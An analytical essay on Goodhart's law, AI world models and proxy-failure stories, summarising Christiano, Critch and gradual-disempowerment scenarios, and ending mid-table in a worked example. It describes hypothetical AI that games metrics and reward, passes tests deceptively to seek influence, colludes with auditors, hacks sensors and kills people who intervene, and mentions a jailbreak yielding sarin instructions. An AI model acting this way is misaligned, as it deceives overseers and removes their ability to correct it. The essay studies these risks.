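# Poorly grounded AI in proxy-failure stories: does a lack of understanding cause the failure or prevent it?

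## What is a proxy-failure story, and what does it mean to call an AI poorly grounded?

In a proxy-failure story, an AI system raises a measured quantity while the outcome people wanted gets worse. The quantity might be profit, clicks on news articles, or the share of crimes police solve. In modest versions, the damage stays local and someone eventually corrects it. In large versions, such systems come to run so much of the economy and government that people can no longer steer either. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote the best-known story of this kind.

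Critics of AI risk often argue that present-day AI does not understand the world and therefore cannot threaten it. This objection applies to stories about a machine that outwits humanity. It applies less clearly to proxy-failure stories, since a system that does not understand what its target number represents might damage that thing without detecting the harm.

### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

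The target is what people want from a system, and the proxy, or metric, is a measurable quantity that they use in its place. Consider a city that wants safe streets. Safety can't be measured directly, so the mayor tracks the number of crimes that the police record. Recorded crime is a sensible proxy while little depends on it. But once the mayor promotes commanders whose numbers fall, commanders have a reason to lower the number by any means, and recording fewer crimes takes less work than preventing them.

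A parliamentary committee found much the same in England and Wales. It saw strong evidence that police in many areas under-recorded crime, especially rape and other sexual offences (UK Parliament, 2014). It blamed lax compliance with the recording rules and the perverse incentives that numerical targets create. The UK Statistics Authority had already withdrawn its quality mark from the figures, and regular outside audits had stopped in 2007. The committee also complained of the "subordination of data integrity to target-chasing", including among senior leaders (quoted by the fact-checking charity Full Fact in *Police crime figures*).

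Washington, D.C. is a less clear case with a longer history. *Getting the crime rate down*, an older study of the city's figures, quotes a 1969 warning by the psychologist Donald Campbell about "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once statistics become public indicators. In July 2026, the city's inspector general reported that controls on crime reporting had broken down between 2015 and 2025, according to the Associated Press article *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (2026). The police had dissolved an independent review unit in 2013, and classification errors then went uncorrected. The inspector general did not find fraud or intent, but a Republican-led House committee accused a former police chief of pressing subordinates to lower the figures. On either account, the figures stopped being a reliable measure of crime in the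 city.

Goodhart's law describes the general pattern, in which a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, was describing statistical regularities that collapse when someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalizes the idea. Every state of the world *s* has a true value *G(s)*, the goal, and a measured value *M(s)*. The decision-maker cannot act on *G* directly, and so accepts only states in which *M(s)* reaches some threshold *c*. This can go wrong in four ways, which often occur together.

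The simplest involves only chance. If the metric equals the goal plus random noise, *M = G + noise*, then picking a high *M* means picking lucky noise along with real merit. Suppose true safety and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width across districts. A district that scores ten points above average is then, on average, only five points safer than average. This effect occurs with any inexact metric, even when nobody has misunderstood anything.

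A proxy can also fail at extreme values, where its old relationship to the goal may not hold. A five percent fall in reported burglaries probably means fewer burglaries, but a ninety percent fall may well mean that residents have given up reporting them. The decision-maker's own action can also break the link between metric and goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades without changing how much they have learned. Other people can break it too, by responding to the metric for their own reasons. In a story that may be legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it.

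Manheim and Garrabrant say that failures caused by the decision-maker's own intervention may come from a mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or from a simple lack of foresight. What an AI system understands is therefore relevant to these failures.

### World models and grounding

The idea that minds carry a model of their surroundings is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting.

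A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they would change under different actions. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun summarizes it as "state, action, next state". Given the state of the world at time *t* and an imagined action, the model predicts the state at time *t* + 1. A system with such a model can plan by starting from the state it has to reach and searching for a sequence of actions that leads there.

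In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focuses instead on world models, which he defines as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. His examples include databases and video games, which track where each character is and what it is carrying.

World models also come in degrees. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT and applies it to the solar system. A look-up table holds only memorized answers. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier.

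An AI is poorly grounded when its world model is missing, shallow or unreliable about the subjects it acts on. Mitchell describes a neural network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Malignant lesions in the training photographs more often had a ruler beside them, so the network learned to associate rulers with cancer. This was part of why it did well on similar photographs. Grounding is relative to a subject, so a system can be well grounded in computer code and poorly grounded in policing.

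Skeptics mostly have in mind large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. They say these models lack three things, which are easy to confuse with one another.

One is contact with the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots still struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, an account of another interview with him on the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網, gives an everyday example. When someone asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many language models recommend walking because the distance is short, and overlook that the car has to get there too.

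Causal knowledge is a separate matter. A person about to cross a road can imagine what would happen if they stepped out now or waited a few seconds. LeCun complains in that interview that a language model produces sentences about what might happen by repeating patterns from its training text, without simulating the events. Mitchell is more cautious. She knows of little evidence that language models contain detailed causal simulations, but she also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that a network must learn a world model to predict text well.

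Marcus cares most about a stable record of the current situation, and his main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 model to play illegal moves within a few turns. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (July 2026), a blog post signed "jonathan", reports that leading models still lost track of the board and played at barely novice level on the chess test ChessBench. Marcus sees the same fault in a trial in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop. Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

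These gaps can occur separately. A database, for example, keeps excellent records but contains no causal knowledge. The causal gap probably matters most in proxy-failure stories. Software that assigns police patrols doesn't need a body, but it needs some representation of why residents report crimes and what would make them stop reporting them.

### The skeptical argument

The argument that these gaps make current AI safe starts from the premise that dangerous agency needs a good world model. A system that took control away from people would have to plan far ahead, in situations nobody has met before, against opponents who adapt. The argument then holds that current AI lacks such a model and concludes that it is not dangerous in that way.

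LeCun comes closest to holding all of it. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he said in 2024 that before anyone worries about controlling superhuman AI, there should be at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. Cats, he pointed out, have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory and some ability to plan. *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), in the French magazine Alliancy, reports on a talk he gave in Paris in September 2026. In the reporter's paraphrase, LeCun thinks that only an AI superior to humans could bring about the dangers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of, and that language models are far from that because they do not understand the physical world. LeCun also has a stake in the matter because his company, AMI Labs, is building world models as an alternative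 to language models. It has raised $1.03 billion to do so, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a version of this argument for policymakers. It lists AI's weaknesses in long-term planning, memory, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world, and concludes that general intelligence is far off and there is plenty of time to make it safe.

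LeCun also has a defence that does not depend on world models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Emily Forlini (2026) asked him about the year's incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He blamed badly built containment and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". This may reassure people who fear that machines will rebel, but it is less reassuring about proxy failure, because those stories begin with a system that does exactly what somebody asked.

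Marcus accepts that current AI lacks a good world model, but he does not conclude that it is safe. He writes that relying on language models without explicit world models puts lives at risk, and he has long warned that mediocre AI with too much power is also dangerous. In one of his examples, Claude had a rule against giving out information useful for chemical weapons, but a simple trick with the wording of a request got it to produce pages of instructions for making sarin gas. Marcus thinks the model could not enforce the rule reliably because it could not relate the words to any model of biology or of the conversation it was in.

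### How far the premise holds in late 2026

It is no longer tenable to say that AI understands nothing. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to do without keeping track of a large and changing body of code. In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, they proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). In The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, a mathematician writes that the old assumption that language models could not do original mathematics "has not aged well". The Brookings judgment that progress was flattening out has not aged well either. LeCun now acknowledges the theorems. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus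 allowed that the system behind an earlier batch of results might be a real step toward general intelligence, or might be a clever use of proof-checking software in a field where machines can verify the answers.

The remaining evidence of poor grounding is narrower, and some of it concerns unfamiliar situations. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect driving directions in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets. Its performance then collapsed because it had no consistent street map to reroute with. In a Tufts University study that Marcus discusses in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the best robot-control model of its type solved a three-block puzzle 34% of the time, and such models failed a four-block version they had not seen. A hybrid with a conventional planner solved the two versions 95% and 78% of the time. These are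 small specialized systems, so the results are better evidence that a system can have skill without understanding than evidence about the best models of late 2026.

The doubt about long-run social effects is harder to test. LeCun and Manyika touch on the reason in their conversation. Detailed prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks, and complex systems can be understood only with the right abstractions. No proof checker can certify that a patrol scheme will leave residents trusting the police in ten years. People are also poor at such predictions, and Goodhart's law was named long before language models existed.

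If these narrower doubts are right, LeCun's own remarks leave open whether poor grounding prevents proxy failure or is one of its causes. He thinks that language models cannot endanger humanity because they do not understand the physical world. But 鉅亨網 also reports him calling them inherently unsafe, partly because nobody can guarantee that an agent built on one will not do something with unforeseen consequences. He mentions a coding agent that wiped a hard drive by mistake. Crime figures can also go wrong either through understanding or without it. An officer who downgrades a robbery on purpose has to know what the statistic is for and who will read it, and could not cheat so well without that knowledge. But an officer can misfile the same robbery by accident without knowing any of this, and may never learn that anything went wrong.

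## Which steps of the stories need an AI that understands the world?

A police officer can make crime figures unreliable with or without understanding them, and the AI systems in the larger proxy-failure stories can do the same to the measures they are given. Some steps in those stories work only if the AI knows a great deal about people and institutions. Others only require the AI to keep finding actions that raise a number, whatever the number stands for. Skepticism about AI world models is a reason to doubt the steps that need this knowledge, but it does little to rule out the others.

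### Goals that trial and error can reach

Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is about measurement, and it starts with a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts his behavior and search it for actions that end in a vote for Alice. Either way, the results come in quickly and are easy to count. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because the answer depends on whether her election would help to create the kind of society he wants, and no quick test measures that. For such goals, Christiano writes, "we need to understand what we are doing and why".

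Christiano gives five pairs of goals, each with one that is easy to measure and one that is hard. An AI can persuade someone without helping them find out what is true, or make them feel less uncertain without adding to their knowledge. It can raise the life satisfaction people report without helping them live well, and reduce reported crimes without preventing any. It can also increase someone's wealth on paper without increasing their real control over resources. The measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap by trying a huge number of strategies.

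The proxies then stop tracking the goals they stand for. Companies, whose service to customers is measured by profit, eventually make that profit mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who want to do some good with their money end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have done so. Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures and coercing citizens. Lawmakers pass laws that seem to address problems, while it becomes harder for anyone to see what the problems are.

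For a while, people keep up by noticing each abuse, improving the proxy and adding restrictions. But the system grows more complicated, until people can no longer work out the next correction by reasoning. They then use trial and error for that too, so the correction process has its own measurable goal. Millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, obstruct later attempts at large-scale reform. People may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really are getting richer for a time. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

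The early steps require only metric skill from the AI, which is the ability to find actions that raise the proxy, whether or not the AI knows what the proxy stands for. For example, an AI can find messages that win votes by trying many and quickly counting the results. The overseers lack a way to score the outcome they actually want, and later they can't follow what the machines are doing.

### Systems that seek influence

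In Part II, training tries out an enormous number of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keeps those that score well. Christiano expects this will probably produce systems with "a detailed understanding of the world" that adapt their behavior to reach specific goals. Some of these systems may seek influence, and they would do well in training because a good score is a good way to gain influence. Tests for good behavior don't reliably remove them, because an influence-seeking system has a strong reason to pass.

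Christiano doesn't know how often training would come across influence-seeking policies. They could be common, because influence is useful for many goals and the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, and it might settle on roughly the right behavior before influence-seeking policies are sophisticated enough to score well. If influence-seekers survive, they make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. They then stop cooperating during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

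Skepticism about whether AI systems have good world models bears directly on Part II. To behave well now in order to gain influence later, a system has to represent who is evaluating it, what they would do if they caught it, and when they would no longer be able to respond. A system without a decent world model can't follow this strategy, so the failure described in Part II wouldn't begin.

The collapse itself is an exception. A local shock pushes some automated systems into conditions unlike their training. They fail, and their failures push other systems into unfamiliar conditions too. Poorly grounded systems, like the language model that could not cope with blocked streets in Manhattan, are probably the most likely to fail like this. But without influence-seekers behind it, such a collapse would be closer to an ordinary accident. For Christiano, the key difference is that afterwards people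 face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of.

### What Part I still requires

Christiano answered "Yes" when the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether the systems in Part I, like those in Part II, have a detailed understanding of the world. The exchange appears in the discussion below Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), in which Ngo had assumed that only the Part II systems have this understanding. He had taken Christiano's phrase about reasoning "honed by trial-and-error" to mean systems whose models of the world were too poor for any other method.

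Christiano explained, "It's only us who are operating by trial and error." People choose among AI systems by their results because they don't know how the systems work. For a goal like preventing crime, the results people can see are not the ones they care about. A comment under Ben Pace's 2020 summary, *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, makes the same correction, that the systems in Part I are "NOT" narrow or non-agentic.

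A Part I with poorly grounded AI is therefore a variant that Christiano did not intend. Ngo's essay is a good source of objections to that variant, because he thought he was criticizing it. He asks how anyone would train a system on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest a few months later, and how a police AI would prevent surveys from revealing the true extent of police failures. Pushing a number to an extreme against inventive human opponents requires accounting for many things that are hard to measure, and Ngo thinks this takes reasoning roughly as powerful and general as a human's.

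He is less skeptical about manipulation, because people supply plenty of feedback about what moves them, influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough that old data stay useful. An AI that couldn't out-argue people in general might still be very good at emotional appeals.

On this view, some of the abuses on Christiano's list need much more understanding than others. Manipulating consumers and telling investors what they like to hear both look feasible for a system with a lot of feedback and little else. Capturing a regulator would need more understanding, because it takes months or years, offers few chances to practice, and goes differently if the regulator expects it. For suppressing complaints, the understanding needed depends on the method. A system that tests different complaint forms might discover that longer forms bring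 in fewer complaints, without representing why, but hiding a scandal from investigators requires planning.

Whether a step needs an AI that understands the world depends largely on how quickly results arrive. Ngo described Facebook's news feed as weakly steering society toward political polarization. Christiano replied that this was roughly like saying that a toaster steers the world toward more toast. The feed does not choose posts for their long-term political effects, so a more powerful feed would not necessarily be better at polarizing people. He thought that A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of something to different users and keeps the one that scores better, came much closer to steering. If companies ran such tests across more people and over longer periods, they would push society toward whatever they were selecting for, and nothing in the process would have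 to understand the effects.

However, the wait for each result limits the number of trials. In ten years, a city could run about 520 trials in a row if it can judge a patrol scheme after one week, but only ten if each result takes a year. Christiano agrees that such methods can steer the very long-term future only if lessons from short periods carry over to long ones.

He thinks capable systems may well manage that. If training already works on every timescale from one second to one month, it has covered about six orders of magnitude, and going from a month to two years adds roughly one more. Ngo answers that the task changes, because reducing reported crime over 100 minutes has very little in common with reducing it over a year. Ngo's objection is strongest against a poorly grounded system, which has no good model of what changes between the short task and the long one.

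This gives overseers some protection. Ngo distinguishes between feedback that is easy enough to collect for training and feedback that people can use to judge an AI after deployment. A system that has learned only from daily crime reports has had no practice at fooling a yearly survey of victims. Christiano expects the gap between the two to be smaller, because developers will look for ways to train systems that also do well on the slower checks. He thinks they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans.

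The protection also depends on somebody running the slow check and acting on it. The police in Washington, D.C. got rid of their own review unit, so that check was lost without an AI having to outwit it.

A more modest version of Christiano's story survives these objections. Manipulation could keep improving as long as people keep supplying feedback, and overseers could keep missing what their proxies leave out. Organized resistance to reform is harder to explain without systems that know what a reform is. Ngo suspects that millions of simple optimizers would mostly cancel each other out. He also doubts that institutions would hand over so much power in the first place, which is a question about the overseers rather than the AI.

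### When the AI understands and people no longer do

The machines in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) clearly understand a great deal. "Outer" alignment concerns whether people train an AI on the right goal. In this story, the systems faithfully learn to make things look good to human judges, which turns out to be the wrong goal. Christiano made the technical problem in the story harder, and society more competent, than he expects them to be.

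Machine learning first runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and then helps design new factories and the robots inside them. AI systems invest money based on audits that other AI systems write. Automated systems prepare to command drones in wars too fast for people to follow. After a while, people can't evaluate a factory design by examining it, because they don't know what the robots are doing or why. They judge by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, the numbers in investors' accounts go up, and American cities stay safe in war games.

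Some mishaps happen along the way. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the city's outgoing communications to make everything look fine.

These are easy to fix. Developers add a large penalty when fraud is discovered, use the corrected figures when an audit proves wrong, and also watch the city by satellite. The models learn what fraud is because there is plenty of data about it, and they plan to avoid anything people would eventually recognize as fraud.

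The fixes change what kind of AI the story requires. A poorly grounded system could plausibly have caused the early mishaps. An adviser that buys whatever reports the highest returns will probably buy into a Ponzi scheme eventually. A search through thousands of simulated battles could find the communications trick even if the software had no idea what a city is. Once the penalties are in place, crude cheating stops working. The systems that still score well are those that can predict what auditors will discover next year, so competent oversight favors AI with a good model of its overseers.

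People keep adding cameras and auditing the auditors, while the economy they are watching becomes harder to understand. Human chief executives can sound as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants give them talking points. At first, watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, but later nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. Some AI auditors report no problem, while others, whose training made them more skeptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in a way people would understand.

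In the end, the machines hack some sensors and destroy others, seize data centers, and replace the training data with data that is always good news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene. This is an extreme case of metric tampering, which means raising the reading by interfering with the measurement or with the people who report it.

A poorly grounded system could not do this, because it would need to understand computer security and human reactions. It would also need machines that can win a physical fight, so LeCun's point that robots still struggle with household chores counts against this ending more than against anything in Part I.

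Christiano is a bit skeptical that society would be as competent and unified as it is in the story. He thinks another family of stories is also likely, in which disorder starts much earlier, with AI committing fraud and stealing widely while the means of correcting it break down. That version, which he does not develop, would require less understanding from the AI because nobody would have prevented the crude failures.

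### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes a disaster that no single person or machine causes. The story begins with "management assistant" software, which reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly and even handle some of their conflicts. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. With the help of robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, they eventually need nothing from companies outside the group. Critch calls this group the production web.

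Each company's objective is loosely to maximize production, but its actual objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that training shaped in the early days to yield productive business practices. Regulators lose the paper trail when the companies switch to digital currencies. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Abundant cheap goods make harm hard to prove in court, because the antitrust standard is consumer welfare. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives leave out human survival, the facilities are too well defended to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

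Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The overall course stays the same because competition to produce drives every version. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to unfold the same way whichever people or machines carry out each step.

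The software in these stories has to be good at business, engineering and negotiation. Claude, which could not keep to its own decision about discount codes, would soon have failed in the production web. But no single system needs to understand the whole process, and a company can use up oxygen even if its software has no representation of the fact that people breathe it. The later steps require more understanding, because a company that defends its facilities against governments has to anticipate what those governments will do. In Critch's fastest version, automated organizations model human institutions extremely reliably, uncover private information and use news sites to shape opinion. A skeptic who rejects that version still has to address the slow beginning of the others.

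Critch also describes a "flash war", which requires almost no understanding from the AI. Two countries set their warning systems to retaliate automatically, one system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. This is a serious danger from poorly grounded AI, but it is a false alarm rather than a proxy failure because the system was not optimizing any metric.

### Can AI replace human workers and still be poorly grounded?

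*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever seeks power. It says that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people. Around 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labor, a share that has changed little for over a century, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The third and fourth of the paper's six claims describe separate ways AI could upset this arrangement.

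The third claim is that if institutions need less human labor and thought, people will have less influence over them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or give them a say, much as governments with large oil revenues can become less responsive to their citizens. People could lose this influence without any proxy failure inside an AI system, even if every system understood its job fully and did it well.

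The fourth claim is that where institutions already reward outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Kulveit and colleagues point out that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive, and that AI could search for psychological weaknesses more efficiently. This is the kind of proxy failure Christiano describes in Part I, and skill at optimizing a metric may be enough to cause it.

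The loss of participation seems to require much more capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "superior substitute for human cognition" across a broad range of work. They contrast it with the calculator, which did arithmetic but left people to decide when and how to use it. AI increasingly does the work and makes those decisions too. Software with a shallow model of ports or power grids would fail in the first unusual storm, and its owners would have to call people back to work. This supports the skeptical argument, because if the skeptics are right about AI in general, institutions will go on needing people, and people will keep their leverage.

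Employers don't always wait for AI to match human quality, though. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI can supply companionship, mentoring and therapy to far more people than humans can, which encourages adoption even when each conversation is worse than one with a human. AI-made songs and pictures spread because they are cheap and easy to personalize.

An employer also compares workers with software on the parts of a job it can measure, and many jobs include parts it doesn't measure. A clerk who processes benefit claims may notice that a rule is hurting the people it was supposed to help. Software might process the claims faster but miss the problem. An office that replaces the clerk would then lose some target understanding, which is knowledge of the target and of when the proxy stops tracking it. The office may not realize this, because it never measured that part of the clerk's work.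 Kulveit and colleagues make a related point about security forces, whose members can restrain a government by refusing orders.

Grounding also varies by subject. An AI might understand freight well enough to replace every dispatcher in a town and still have a poor model of what the town needs. AI that replaces human labor on a large scale probably has to be well grounded in the work, but it doesn't have to be well grounded in human welfare. Better grounding in welfare would not restore the dispatchers' leverage, so how much people would lose, and whether they could get it back, depends on more than what the AI understands.

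The table compares what each story requires. The row for Part I covers both Christiano's own version and the more modest one with poorly grounded AI.

| Story | What the AI must understand | What the overseers fail to understand | Is physical skill necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I: easily measured goals | Little for persuasion and simple gaming; much more for extortion or hiding failures | How to measure what they want, and later how the whole system works | No |
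| Part II: influence-seeking | Its evaluators, its own position and when people can no longer respond | Which systems are only behaving well for now | Not always; influence can grow through legal means or deception |
| Captured sensors (Christiano, 2021) | Fraud, audits, security and what people will later discover | What the factories, drones and auditors are really doing | Yes |
| Production web | Business, engineering and negotiation, and later governments | Whether the companies serve people or appease them | Yes |
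| Gradual disempowerment: lost participation | The work it takes over, though not human welfare | How far their influence depended on being needed | For manual and military work |
| Gradual disempowerment: bad incentives | Possibly little, given enough feedback | How much harm the existing incentives can do | No |

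## How could a lack of understanding be a cause of the failure?

Several steps in the proxy-failure stories require little understanding from the AI, but this does not show that the lack of understanding causes the harm. When a car without a radio crashes, we don't blame the missing radio. Poor grounding is a cause only if a better-grounded system in the same position would have done less damage.

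### The argument and its premises

No single author makes the whole argument. Its parts come from work on Goodhart's law, on causal reasoning and on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Put together, they run like this:

1. The system can find actions that raise the proxy.
2. It does not grasp when the proxy and the target separate.
3. A system that grasped this would act differently and do less harm.
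4. So the lack of understanding contributes to the harm.

The claim that systems can raise a proxy needs the least defense, at least where results come back quickly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes what happens when developers train a large model against an imperfect evaluator. Early in training, outputs that score well also tend to be good. Further training pushes the model toward kinds of output that barely appeared in the data used to build the evaluator, and superficial features start to earn the high scores. This can happen without the model representing that its work is getting worse.

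Raising a proxy isn't always harmful, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. Suppose an editor picks the most-clicked news article. It will usually be a good one if most articles get slightly more or fewer clicks than they deserve, but it will probably be a hoax if a handful of hoaxes get a thousand times more clicks than they deserve.

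Hardly any system can predict exactly when its proxy will fail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the point of failure in advance, because people cannot express the true goal mathematically. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth also considers it difficult for both humans and AI systems to know when proxies are failing. This makes premise 2 easy to accept, but it creates a problem for the argument, because a better world model would not have helped if nobody could have foreseen the failure. The argument therefore works best where the AI lacked knowledge that was available. For example, any experienced editor knows that a headline promising a cure for cancer will attract clicks and disappoint readers.

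The weakest claim is that a system with this knowledge would act differently. If training rewards a system only for clicks, the system has no reason to use what it knows about disappointed readers. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whichever future scores highest on a function entered by its user. If a user asks it to get their elderly mother out of a burning building, it may get her out by blowing up the building. A human rescuer would not consider that plan. But giving the pump more knowledge about mothers would change nothing, because it would still choose the future with the highest score.

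People still argue about how to read that essay. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* describes one side's view that the essay made common sense look very hard to give to an AI, and that language models then acquired it fairly easily. It attributes a reply to Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, that the difficulty was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. If the reply is right, premise 3 fails for any system that pursues only its proxy. It could still hold for a system that is trying to serve readers and wrongly treats clicks as a sign of success.

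### A causal test

One way to check whether a lack of understanding causes the failure is to give the system an understanding of the target and see whether the harm falls. Everything else has to stay the same, including the system's incentive and the actions it can take. Its incentive, or aim, is whatever determines its choice when the proxy and the target conflict. The system doesn't have to want anything in the human sense.

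If a news recommender aims at clicks and has no understanding of what makes an article worth reading, it will promote misleading headlines whenever they get more clicks. If it gained that understanding but still chose articles by clicks, it would promote the same headlines. The harm would not fall, so the lack of understanding was not a cause of it.

Now suppose the system aims to inform readers, but takes clicks as evidence that it is succeeding. If it lacks target understanding, it will promote the misleading headlines too, but it will stop once it has that understanding. In this case the lack of understanding was a cause of the failure, and premise 3 holds.

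The test gives an awkward result when a system both aims at clicks and lacks understanding of the target. Adding the understanding alone does not help, and neither does correcting the aim alone, since the system would still rely on clicks. Neither fault passes the test as a cause, although fixing both would end the harm. Philosophers discuss the same problem in cases such as two arsonists who each light a fire big enough to burn down the house. A sensible answer is that both faults contribute, because fixing the system requires fixing both. The argument therefore survives here in a weaker form, in which poor grounding is part of what is wrong with such a system, even though better grounding alone would not make it safe.

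*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example that shows why both repairs matter. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. A second drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so again 80% survive. But 10% of the patients who take the second drug die when they would have lived without it. A system that uses only survival rates cannot tell the two drugs apart. It needs a causal model of what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.

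The choice between the drugs depends on the system's objective as well as its causal model. Richens and colleagues also change the objective from *U*, the benefit to the patient, to *U − λh*, where *h* is the harm the action causes and *λ* is the weight on that harm. If *λ* is zero, a system could calculate the harm perfectly and still be indifferent between the drugs. A high *λ* can lead to a less harmful choice with little loss of benefit. In their model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trial data, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

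They also prove that any objective that depends only on outcomes and actions, and not on what would otherwise have happened, will favor needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. Retraining the system in the new environment does not prevent this. The theorem requires only that the user's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes. However, it proves only that such a change exists, not how likely one is. The theorem also concerns harm to individuals, which can occur even when the objective measures exactly the right outcome. It is therefore good evidence that safety can require causal knowledge, but it covers a wider problem than bad proxies.

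### A worked example

Suppose a news system has ten units of effort to divide among quality *q*, clickbait *c* and tampering *t*. Tampering could mean tricking readers into clicking by accident. The results are:

clicks = *q* + 2*c* + 5*t*

real value = *q* − *c* − 3*t*

In the past, only quality varied. Clickbait and tampering stayed at zero, so clicks and value both equaled *q* and were perfectly correlated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a correlation in past data does not show that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target. More of the same data would not help, because it would fit the true formula and a formula in which clickbait is good for readers equally well. To tell the two apart, somebody has to try some clickbait and measure something other than clicks, such as what readers remember a week later.

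A click-driven system that knows only about quality and clickbait puts all ten units of effort into clickbait, which earns two clicks per unit, while quality earns one. It gets 20 clicks and produces a value of −10. Once it discovers tampering, it moves all its effort to that, gets 50 clicks and produces a value of −30.

A value-driven system that trusts clicks and knows the same two actions also chooses clickbait and ends at −10. It differs in expecting a value of +20, because clicks have always matched value before. With target understanding, it chooses quality and produces +10. The table shows more combinations.

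| What the system aims at | Actions it knows | Does it understand the target? | Choice | Clicks | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Quality | No | *q* = 10 | 10 | +10 |
| Clicks | Quality, clickbait | No | *c* = 10 | 20 | −10 |
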